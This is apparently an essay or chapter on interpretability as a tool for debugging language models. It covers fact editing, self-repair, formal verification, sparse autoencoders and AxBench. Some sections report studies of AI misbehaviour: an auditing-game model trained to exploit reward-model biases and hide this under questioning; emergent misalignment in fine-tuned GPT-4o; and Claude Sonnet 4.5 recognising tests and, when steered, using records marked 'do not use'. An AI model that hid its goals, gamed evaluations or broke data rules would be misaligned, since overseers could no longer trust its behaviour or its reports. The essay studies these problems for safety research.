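After the edit to Curie, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It still called the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer, as it had before the edit. ROME therefore came much closer than fine-tuning to meeting both repair conditions, though its score on similar subjects fell by 2.7 points. The researchers considered it a tool for studying how models store facts and did not propose it as a practical repair method. It edits one fact at a time and only in one direction, so teaching the model that the Space Needle is in Seattle would not teach it that Seattle's famous landmark is the Space Needle. That would require a separate edit.

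### Where a fact is and where to change it

ROME's success seemed to confirm the location that causal tracing had found. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of a ROME edit there. They measured success as

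rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before),

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. A rise from 0.02 to 0.99 gives 0.97/0.98 ≈ 0.99.

Tracing did not show where to edit. Facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6, ROME's default in this model, were no easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that editors normally change, but edits to those layers still worked.

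Hase and colleagues got similar results with editing methods other than ROME, with other measures of success, and when they tried to erase a fact or strengthen it. These tests matter because the comparison using ROME alone might not be informative. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which left little for tracing to predict. Tracing helped most on an artificial task, in which they edited the model to give the right answer despite the noise used in tracing, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation. They tested short factual prompts on models that are small by today's standards, so the result may not hold for other kinds of behaviour.

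Their explanation is that tracing shows which activations carry a fact when the model runs normally, whereas an edit succeeds wherever new weights can override that information. This may be possible in many places because information builds up gradually from layer to layer. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

This means that an accurate trace may not show a debugger the best place to make a repair, and that a successful repair does not confirm the trace. If the edit overrides the old fact without erasing it, the model could still give the old answer to prompts worded in ways the edit doesn't cover.

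Later researchers have relied less on tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, skips the tracing step and applies ROME at a software library's default layer. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) notes that causal tracing often lacks precision, although studies have consistently linked factual knowledge to MLP blocks, usually across many layers. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research concerns facts, so whether other kinds of learning follow the same pattern is an open question.

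Researchers also test edits more rigorously than they did in 2022. *ALOE* (2026) separates what to write from its "address", the activations on which the edit should act. An edit to someone's birthplace should work for every wording of the question without changing the model's answer about that person's employer. If the address is too narrow, the edit misses rewordings, and if it is too broad, it changes other facts. Existing editors have disturbed other facts about the same subject and damaged knowledge beyond the intended scope. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 test called QAEdit, in which edits that had worked on the original prompt became less reliable when users asked natural questions, when the model wrote freely, or when further edits followed. An editor can thus achieve removal when the domain is fixed templates but not when it is ordinary questions.

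Edits also often fail to update implied facts, which reveals a problem with the preservation condition. If an edit is meant to make a model treat Pierre Curie as a physician, some of its answers about his career should also change, even though they were correct before the edit. Strict preservation would forbid this. The engineer therefore has to decide which other answers the correction should change before she can check for unintended changes.

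### Self-repair

Ablating the three name movers in GPT-2 small had little effect because backup heads took over. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also describes it in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. The researchers were surprised to find it in models trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop.

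They found that late MLP layers reduce the logit of the model's most likely token, which can also hide damage. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the right answer's logit and a late MLP layer normally subtracts a third of that, or 1. If the attention layer is removed, the MLP layer no longer subtracts that 1, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual attention heads. In Pythia-1B, for example, the researchers ran the test on a million tokens of text. They replaced a head's output with its output from another text and calculated

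self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect,

where the direct effect is what the head itself adds to that logit. If the direct effect falls from 2.0 to 0.1 but the logit falls by only 0.7, then self-repair is −0.7 − (−1.9) = 1.2. To avoid measuring noise, the researchers averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though the compensation was incomplete.

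Self-repair can make a cause look weaker than it is. In this example, the head contributed 2.0 to the logit, but the ablation suggests a contribution of only 0.7. If the compensation were complete, the head would seem irrelevant. B might never occur without M on ordinary inputs, so coverage would hold, yet B could still occur when a researcher switches M off. The warning light misleads in the opposite way, because its activity matches the failure but does not help cause it.

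An engineer therefore can't predict from M's normal contribution how much of a fault will remain after she disables M. She could ablate components in combination, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible sets. She may not need to search so widely, because *The Hydra Effect* also reports that ablating one layer usually affects only a few later ones. Somani answers that a formal search of the domain would find any bypass and produce an input that demonstrates it, whereas testing a sample of inputs could miss one.

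### The auditing game

In the examples so far, the engineer knew what was wrong. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a fault that someone had hidden. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four human teams examined a model with a secret objective, which was to exploit biases in the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. Researchers had first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 such biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

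In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that multiple teams found the problem and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. This shows that the tools can help in such a search, but not that the teams needed them.

Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, so that others could test their own methods on it. The rebuilt model also exploited biases left out of the second stage of training, which suggests that it had learned a general objective. Before the researchers trained it to resist questioning, an automated interrogator could get it to reveal this objective. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the interrogator already knew the objective. Two indirect methods also failed, one in which the model wrote the user's side of a conversation and one in which it completed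 a text about "the assistant". With the original model, these methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder. They added up each feature's activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and examined the 20 strongest features. One was active where the model recommended films, gave needless decimal places or quoted a country's population, habits that otherwise seem unrelated. It was also active on the synthetic documents about the biases. However, in the original Llama the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical material, so it probably violates exclusivity. The researchers did not report switching it off, and they don't know whether it would have helped a team in the game.

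The game tested whether teams could find out what B is, a step that comes before localisation. They did not have to trace the objective to a mechanism or remove it. The replication began localisation, but its evidence is still correlational. Amodei sees this kind of diagnosis as a main use of interpretability and compares it to an MRI scan, which a doctor repeats after treatment to see whether the patient is recovering. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

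### Persona features

OpenAI researchers got further with a fault called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for advice in a single field, each paired with a wrong answer. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers used 44 such prompts to measure misalignment, which they defined as an intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. They searched for the cause in four steps:

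1. They ran GPT-4o on the prompts before and after fine-tuning, and compared the average activations of 2.1 million sparse-autoencoder features.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activations had risen the most, on average, across nine badly trained models.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and selected the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. For each feature, they limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
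4. They subtracted the same ten directions from the activations of the misaligned models.

Adding any of the ten features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The most effective feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Its average activation also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes indicated misalignment before the models' answers did.

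This is much better evidence of a cause than showing that a feature accompanies the behaviour. It does not establish coverage or exclusivity, because the researchers compared averages over prompts and did not show that every malicious answer depends on the feature. Nine other features also have an effect, which suggests there may be other routes to the same behaviour. The researchers also chose the features by their effect on the same 44 prompts, so the effect could be smaller on new ones, although it held across several misaligned models.

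Steering against the toxic persona nearly removed the misalignment on those prompts. The limit on incoherence is a very weak form of preservation, because it allows one answer in ten to become incoherent and a coherent answer can still be worse than it was before. Wang and colleagues thus reached the intervention stage with an approximate localisation. Training on 200 harmless examples also suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, without using the feature.

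### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%. The score was misleading because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the direction for this awareness from its activations, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes how researchers compared the model's features over the course of training on "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Some were emails designed to trick it into blackmail, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Over training, a feature for "fake or suspicious content" became markedly more active on the honeypots. In one simulated task, the model had to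 train a content filter and came across 4.1 million user records marked "do not use". It normally left them alone, but when the researchers inhibited the feature, it used the records and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

Such an artificial change doesn't show how much the feature matters when the model runs normally. The researchers therefore took ten responses to each of 100 honeypot prompts and tested whether this feature and three related ones could predict the model's behaviour. Among responses that did not mention being tested, the features distinguished aligned from misaligned ones only weakly, though better than chance. The features also tended to be more active when the model said it was in a test, but they might only have reflected what it had just written. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the prompts alone, before the model had written anything, the relationship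 remained but was even weaker.

The localisation is therefore partial. Anthropic says it does not understand the mechanism. The model might be behaving strategically because it expects to be judged, or recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. In either case, the result does not show that the model was secretly worse than its predecessors. It did not misbehave more often than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any of the steering experiments.

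The rate in real use may also differ from 8%. A feature for fake or suspicious content may help the model detect real fraud, and inhibiting it would then remove that ability along with the awareness of being tested. Anthropic concludes that developers need more realistic tests.

The audit reached the intervention stage, but used the intervention only for diagnosis. The researchers dealt with a fault in the test, which had stopped measuring what it was meant to measure. Subtracting the direction made the model behave worse, and nobody would release it in that state. Repairing the model would require a different change that stops the misconduct even when the model does not suspect a test, and that leaves its sound answers unchanged.

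## Certifying that a repair holds

Certification, the last stage of debuggability, requires a proof that both repair conditions, removal and preservation, hold for every input in the domain D. Engineers normally test a repaired model on only a sample of inputs, which can miss failures on inputs nobody thought to try. Certification is the most demanding stage because a single exception refutes the claim.

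### Sampling and enumeration

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100 tokens and D contains every sequence of three tokens, for a total of 100³ = 1,000,000 inputs. A computer can run the repaired model on all of them, and if it never fails, this proves that the repair holds on D. The same method would work for the 198,000 sentences in the earlier example, where the engineer could run the original and the repaired model on every sentence and compare the answers.

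Now suppose that she tests only 10,000 of the million inputs, chosen at random, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

This drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. So about 300 bad inputs could remain. If only one input were bad, she would have to test 950,000 different inputs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

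With a more realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and sequences of ten, D contains 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, inputs. A computer that checked a trillion of them per second would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years. Sampling still gives the same bound after 10,000 clean tests, because the bound does not depend on the size of D. But that bound, 3 in 10,000, now allows for up to 3 × 10⁴³ bad inputs. To show that there are none, the engineer needs a method that can deal with many inputs at once.

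### How a verifier searches for a counterexample

Neural network verification is such a method. It uses a program called a verifier, which takes a description of the network, the permitted inputs and the failure the engineer wants to exclude. The verifier either finds a permitted input that produces the failure, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

The method works best on networks built from ReLUs, units that compute max(0, x). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once the verifier has assumed which units are on and which are off, the rest of the network is linear, and standard algorithms for linear inequalities can settle the question. Take an invented network with two ReLUs,

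y = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1),

and the claim that y is never negative when x is between 0 and 2. The verifier looks for a negative y in each of four cases:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs in this case | Output | Can y be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x | No |
| On | On | 1 to 2 | 2 − x | No |
| Off | Off | Only 0 | 0 | No |
| Off | On | None | | No |

These four checks prove the claim for infinitely many values of x. If the engineer extends the domain to 3, the second case yields a counterexample, such as x = 2.5, where y = −0.5.

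A network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Their verifier lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searches for a solution, corrects them one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only when necessary. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier verifiers had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

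Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also works out the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, so it can skip the case where a unit is off if that unit's input is always positive. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that can also output a certificate for a separate program to check, so that users need not trust the verifier itself. Researchers used Marabou to check whether users of a computing cluster could get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating the resources they needed. Marabou proved that they could not for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, and found violations in others.

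Transformers are harder to verify, mainly because of attention. Leaving out a scaling factor, an attention head calculates

weight on token j = exp(q · kⱼ) / the sum over i of exp(q · kᵢ)

and then adds up the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In a ReLU network, the verifier only has to multiply unknown quantities by fixed weights. Here q, k and the value vectors all depend on the input, so it has to multiply unknowns by each other, and the exponential function is not linear in any region. The rescaling step in a transformer adds square roots and divisions.

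A verifier can replace such operations with upper and lower bounds, but it loses precision. If x is between −1 and 1, then x · x is between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors as independent can only bound the product between −1 and 1. Over many layers, these errors can grow until the verifier can no longer rule out failures that never happen.

### Compact proofs

Knowing a network's mechanism might shorten a proof about its performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 transformers with one layer and one attention head, trained from different random starting points. Each model read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

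The models all use much the same mechanism. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number that is one smaller, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Each proof has two parts: a program that calculates a figure from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument that this figure never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations its program performs. The longest proof runs the model on every sequence. For a shorter one, they showed that the model must be right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. In the shortest proofs, the program also treats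 all sufficiently small numbers together, because the model's attention to a number depends mainly on how large the number is.

Where the explanation has gaps, the program assumes the worst. It gives each unexplained component whatever value would harm the model most, instead of its average. Four of the 102 proof strategies show the effect:

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
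|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for impossible combinations | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |

The unexplained dimensions are the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour, given the explanation. Proofs that used more understanding left fewer of them and were shorter, but guaranteed less. How much they guaranteed depended on how faithful the explanation was. For example, some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for models that came closer to meeting this assumption. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

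A small example illustrates the correction missing from the last row. Suppose one component contributes y and another contributes −y, with y between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but if the program takes the worst case of each separately, it gets 0 + (−10) = −10. No single value of y produces both worst cases. Gross and colleagues could correct this kind of error where they understood how the components were related. Elsewhere the model contained small irregularities that looked like noise, and they had to assume that these combined in the worst possible way. When they approximated each of the matrices involved in attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless.

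None of the shorter proofs could certify a repair. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers, while the average model makes about 13,000. To prove that a fault is gone, an engineer needs a bound of exactly 100% on the relevant inputs, and any slack in the proof keeps the bound below that.

### Proofs about circuits

Verifiers can also check whether a circuit is faithful to its network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small image classifiers. They fed the same input to the network and to a candidate circuit, and asked a verifier whether the two outputs could differ by more than a tolerance δ anywhere in a small region around each of a set of images:

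|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region.

They removed components one at a time and kept each removal only if the verifier could prove that this condition still held. For comparison, they ran the same procedure but checked the condition only on sampled inputs. The circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits did so every time, by construction, and were only slightly larger, averaging 16 neurons instead of 13 for handwritten digits. But finding a proven circuit took about ten minutes for the digits, instead of a third of a second, and 50 minutes for a dataset of small colour photographs.

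This is good evidence that a circuit can pass tests on samples and still fail on inputs very close to them. The proof shows that the circuit agrees with the network near the chosen images, but not that the network's outputs for those images are correct. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both this approach and compact proofs still work only on small models.

### Somani's own attempts

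Somani announced a project of his own, *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), in the same month as his post on the field's goals. Its aim is to turn a circuit into a short program and prove that the two are equivalent. All the results below are self-reported. The method has four steps:

1. Take a small circuit from the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, such as the one that closes quotation marks.
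2. Train a tiny ReLU network, the surrogate, to match the circuit on every input in a bounded domain, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens from a small vocabulary.
3. Search for a program that does the same job, using a restricted set of building blocks such as counters and toggles.
4. Ask a solver either to prove that the program and the surrogate always agree, or to find an input on which they differ.

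The surrogate uses ReLUs, which a solver can handle, instead of attention. The result applies to the circuit only if the surrogate matches it on the whole domain, and confirming that match requires checking every input.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) reports that the solver proved a program for counting brackets equivalent to its surrogate. A program for quotation marks had matched every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-token counterexample: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. On this input, the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one. The second result shows that a solver can find errors that tests on examples miss, though both tasks are tiny.

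*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues and presents evidence that their circuits do not match the computations of the models they came from. If so, a proof about such a circuit would not apply to the model.

In the same paper, Somani tried to certify a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small. He trained a version with components that are easier to verify and then removed the rescaling step, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. When he looked for small circuits in this version, he repeatedly found some that worked on all the prompts used to select them but failed on a few new prompts. One circuit for choosing a closing bracket was right on 255 of 256 new prompts. A later one was right on all 512, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

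He then changed the model. He replaced the attention pattern of selected heads with fixed programs that choose tokens by identity and position, and retrained only what those heads write to the output. The final circuit has one MLP block and one such head, and it picks the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in the domain. As Somani acknowledges, enumeration is enough to show this. He also proved something that enumeration cannot show, that small changes to the vector just before the output never alter the choice. If m is the difference between the two logits, and u and u′ are the output weights for the two quotation marks, the choice is safe as long as no entry of the vector changes by more than

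m / the sum of |uᵢ − u′ᵢ| over all entries i.

For example, a margin of 3 and a sum of 200 would give a limit of 3/200, or 0.015. The smallest limit for any of the 1,280 actual prompts was 0.01515. The calculation took 67 seconds and required no search, because once the prompt is fixed, only exact arithmetic remains.

The certificate covers only a circuit in a rebuilt model. The evidence for the full model is an ordinary run on the same 1,280 prompts. Before Somani rebuilt the model, he ablated both of the heads he later replaced, and it still got 1,256 prompts right, so other parts of the model could produce most of the behaviour without them. He promised in his post that formal search would expose such bypasses, but he found this one by ablation.

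### Are formal methods indispensable?

Somani argues that debuggability depends on formal methods because only they can support claims that something is impossible or that a change preserves everything in scope. If enumeration counts as a formal method, this follows from the definition of certification. It is less clear that debugging a language model requires certification, and there are three main objections.

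Nobody can define "harmful" precisely enough for a solver. An engineer can prove that a model never outputs a word from a given list, but people can write dangerous instructions in harmless words, and a doctor may need the words on the list. Somani proposes proving narrower claims, for example that a circuit cannot activate a forbidden feature on D. The engineer then has to show by experiment that harm depends on that feature. In OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, ten features could each make the model misaligned, so a proof that the "toxic persona" feature stays inactive would not have ruled out the other nine. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on incomplete understanding.

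Another objection is that the domains where proofs are possible may be too small to matter. For example, a proof that covers 1,280 prompts about quotation marks does not cover the other prompts people write. Somani returns to his comparison with software and replies that proving a browser's sandbox blocks certain kinds of escape removes one class of failure, even if the rest of the program remains unverified.

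This is a good reply for software, where a routine usually has a defined interface and a proof can cover everything that passes through it. But the components of a transformer all write to the same vectors, and when one stops working, others may take over, so a proof about one circuit doesn't limit what the rest of the model can do. The analogy fits the aircraft networks better, because they receive only a few sensor readings, and engineers can specify the full range of each. It could also fit a language model designed so that every output passes through one component. Somani concludes that "we must build the object we can verify", which is a plan for designing new models more than for debugging existing ones.

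The third objection is that statistical assurance may be enough. By the formula above, about three million random tests without a failure would bound the failure rate at one in a million, and the engineer could run them on the complete, unmodified model without understanding its mechanism. For a model that sometimes picks the wrong name, that bound would be ample. Even researchers who work on proofs consider weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, and Hadad and colleagues list statistical guarantees as future work.

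But a statistical bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. An attacker searches for the 300 bad inputs in a million instead of sampling at random, and can reuse any he finds. A proof still holds against him if his inputs are within D. Somani's case is strong when a single failure would do serious harm and someone may be looking for it, provided that the engineer can state the failure precisely and that D includes everything an attacker can enter. Nobody has yet met the second condition for language models open to the public.

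## How each goal changes the choice of method

An engineer who needs a guarantee for every input in a bounded domain has to use enumeration or a verifier, even if the result explains little about the model. Other choices are harder, because a method can serve one goal well and another badly. Sparse autoencoders are a good test case, because researchers have used them for all four goals and have often compared them with simpler alternatives.

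### The training objective of a sparse autoencoder

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a long list z of feature activations, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them. Barez and colleagues give the standard objective, which training minimises, as

the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features inactive, and λ sets its strength. The features' directions normally have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every activation, double every direction and so reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser.

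The two terms conflict. If a single feature ought to have activation a, the value z that minimises (a − z)² + λz is

z = a − λ/2.

With λ = 2, a feature whose activation should be 8 gets 7, and one whose activation should be below 1 gets 0. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage, for example by keeping only the k largest activations and dropping the penalty.

Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoder designs by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. This comparison doesn't test whether people can understand the features, whether the features have the causal effects attributed to them, whether they help improve the model, or whether they help engineers find faults, so it cannot show which goal a better design serves. A design can even score better while serving all four goals worse. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word short"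 by two perpendicular directions of length 1, d₁ and d₂, and its activation at "short" is d₁ + d₂. If the sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of the feature activations, using both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the autoencoder instead learns one feature for "short" that points along d₁ + d₂, it can reconstruct the activation equally well with that feature alone, at an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. But the "starts with S" feature is then inactive on "short", which Barez and colleagues call feature absorption. A reader who trusts the feature's label will make wrong predictions, and an engineer who uses the feature to trace a fault will miss cases it should cover.

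*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests autoencoders on artificial data, where the true features are known. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. In real models, according to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share less than half of their features, although frequent and clear features are more stable. A scientist therefore can't treat an autoencoder's features as an inventory of what the model represents. An engineer who needs only one feature may still find the autoencoder useful if that feature works.

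Legibility scores can mislead when they average over randomly chosen features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that such an average gives a rare feature as much weight as one that is active all the time. Suppose 99 features are clear but each is active on only one token in 10,000, while one incomprehensible feature is active on half of all tokens. The simple average is 99% clear. Weighting the features by how often they are active lowers this to about 2%, which is closer to what someone reading the features on an ordinary sentence would experience.

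### Google DeepMind's change of course

Nanda says his team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of the year, the team tried to improve measures such as reconstruction, and he doesn't think he learned much from this. The team then switched from asking whether it was on its way to a complete decomposition of a model to asking what it could do with the technique.

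Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental regularities in its training data. They expected a probe limited to a few autoencoder features to generalise better to unfamiliar prompts. They trained on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks. Some prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count or, in the test set, a copy of the text in capitals.

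The prediction failed. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fit it and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when trained on the autoencoders' reconstructed activations, which had evidently lost some of the information the task required.

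The researchers do not know why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts and the autoencoder is working as intended. Or the autoencoder may have missed a concept that does exist. Someone who only wants to monitor prompts can use the ordinary probe without knowing which explanation is right, but for a scientist that is the main question.

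The autoencoder's features also revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison, and they admit that this may have helped the ordinary probes, which could otherwise have learned to detect the brackets.

Even this success may not require an autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines could also identify spurious correlations and poor datasets. Autoencoder probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve performance. The accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness in such tasks. Other studies have reported good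 classification with autoencoder features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that these results need not conflict, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, which features they select and which baselines they use. For example, the autoencoders' apparent advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes combine information from several tokens too.

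Smith and colleagues also cite other researchers' poor results on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. One of the few clear successes against baselines was stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, which they consider a rather niche task. They gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept the tool for investigating puzzling failures. Nanda similarly reports that, in his team's experience, autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

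### AxBench

The group that introduced ReFT has tested many of these methods side by side. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers. A method first had to detect whether a passage contained a concept. The test included misleading passages, in which a related word appeared in a different sense. Then the method had to steer the model into bringing the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept (c), its relevance to the instruction (i) and its fluency (f), and the overall score was the harmonic mean,

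3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any rating was zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every line but ignores the question scores nothing.

These are some of the results, averaged over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC, maximum 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of ReFT | Not tested | 0.741 |
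| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it came out of work on activation patching, so the result is less damaging than it looks to the case for interpretability as a source of better tools.

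The linear probe was among the best detectors and among the worst at steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Let an activation be (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and n is some unrelated quantity. A probe with weights (1, −1) computes

(c + n) − n = c,

and so reads the concept perfectly. But adding the direction (1, −1) to the activation also changes its second number, which other components may use for something else. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. If n has the same average in both groups, this gives (1, 0), which is the change the concept itself makes.

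When Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and picked the autoencoder feature that best detected the concept in their training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that an engineer selects because it accompanies a fault may therefore be a poor choice for correcting that fault.

Much of the autoencoder's poor detection performance thus came from its labels, which a language model had written and which Wu and colleagues concede were often shallow. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labels from people instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. After discarding rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches. On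 several forums, steering with these features scored nearly as high as LoRA had on AxBench, but still lower than prompting.

This partly overturns the 2025 result. But the new study used the features that matched best, whereas the original used concepts chosen at random. It therefore shows that some features steer well, but not that a user can find one for whatever concept she needs. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that the concepts were easier. Still, the gap between features and prompts on the concept rating mostly closed, which indicates that the labels described what the features do. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as "controlled damage" to a model and doubt its value in products, but they think it is useful in research because a label that passes a causal test is less likely to be an accident of the dataset. Their result therefore strengthens the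 case for using autoencoders in scientific work more than the case for using them to improve models.

### Pragmatic interpretability as a rule for choosing

Nanda set out his pragmatic programme in December 2025 in response to this kind of experience. As a rule for choosing methods, it has three steps:

1. Name the real goal, which he calls a North Star. An example is to make future models believe that they are not being tested.
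2. Choose a measurable proxy task that tracks the goal.
3. Try the simplest method first, and use a complicated one only if simpler ones fail.

He cites the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a simple difference between activations served as the steering direction.

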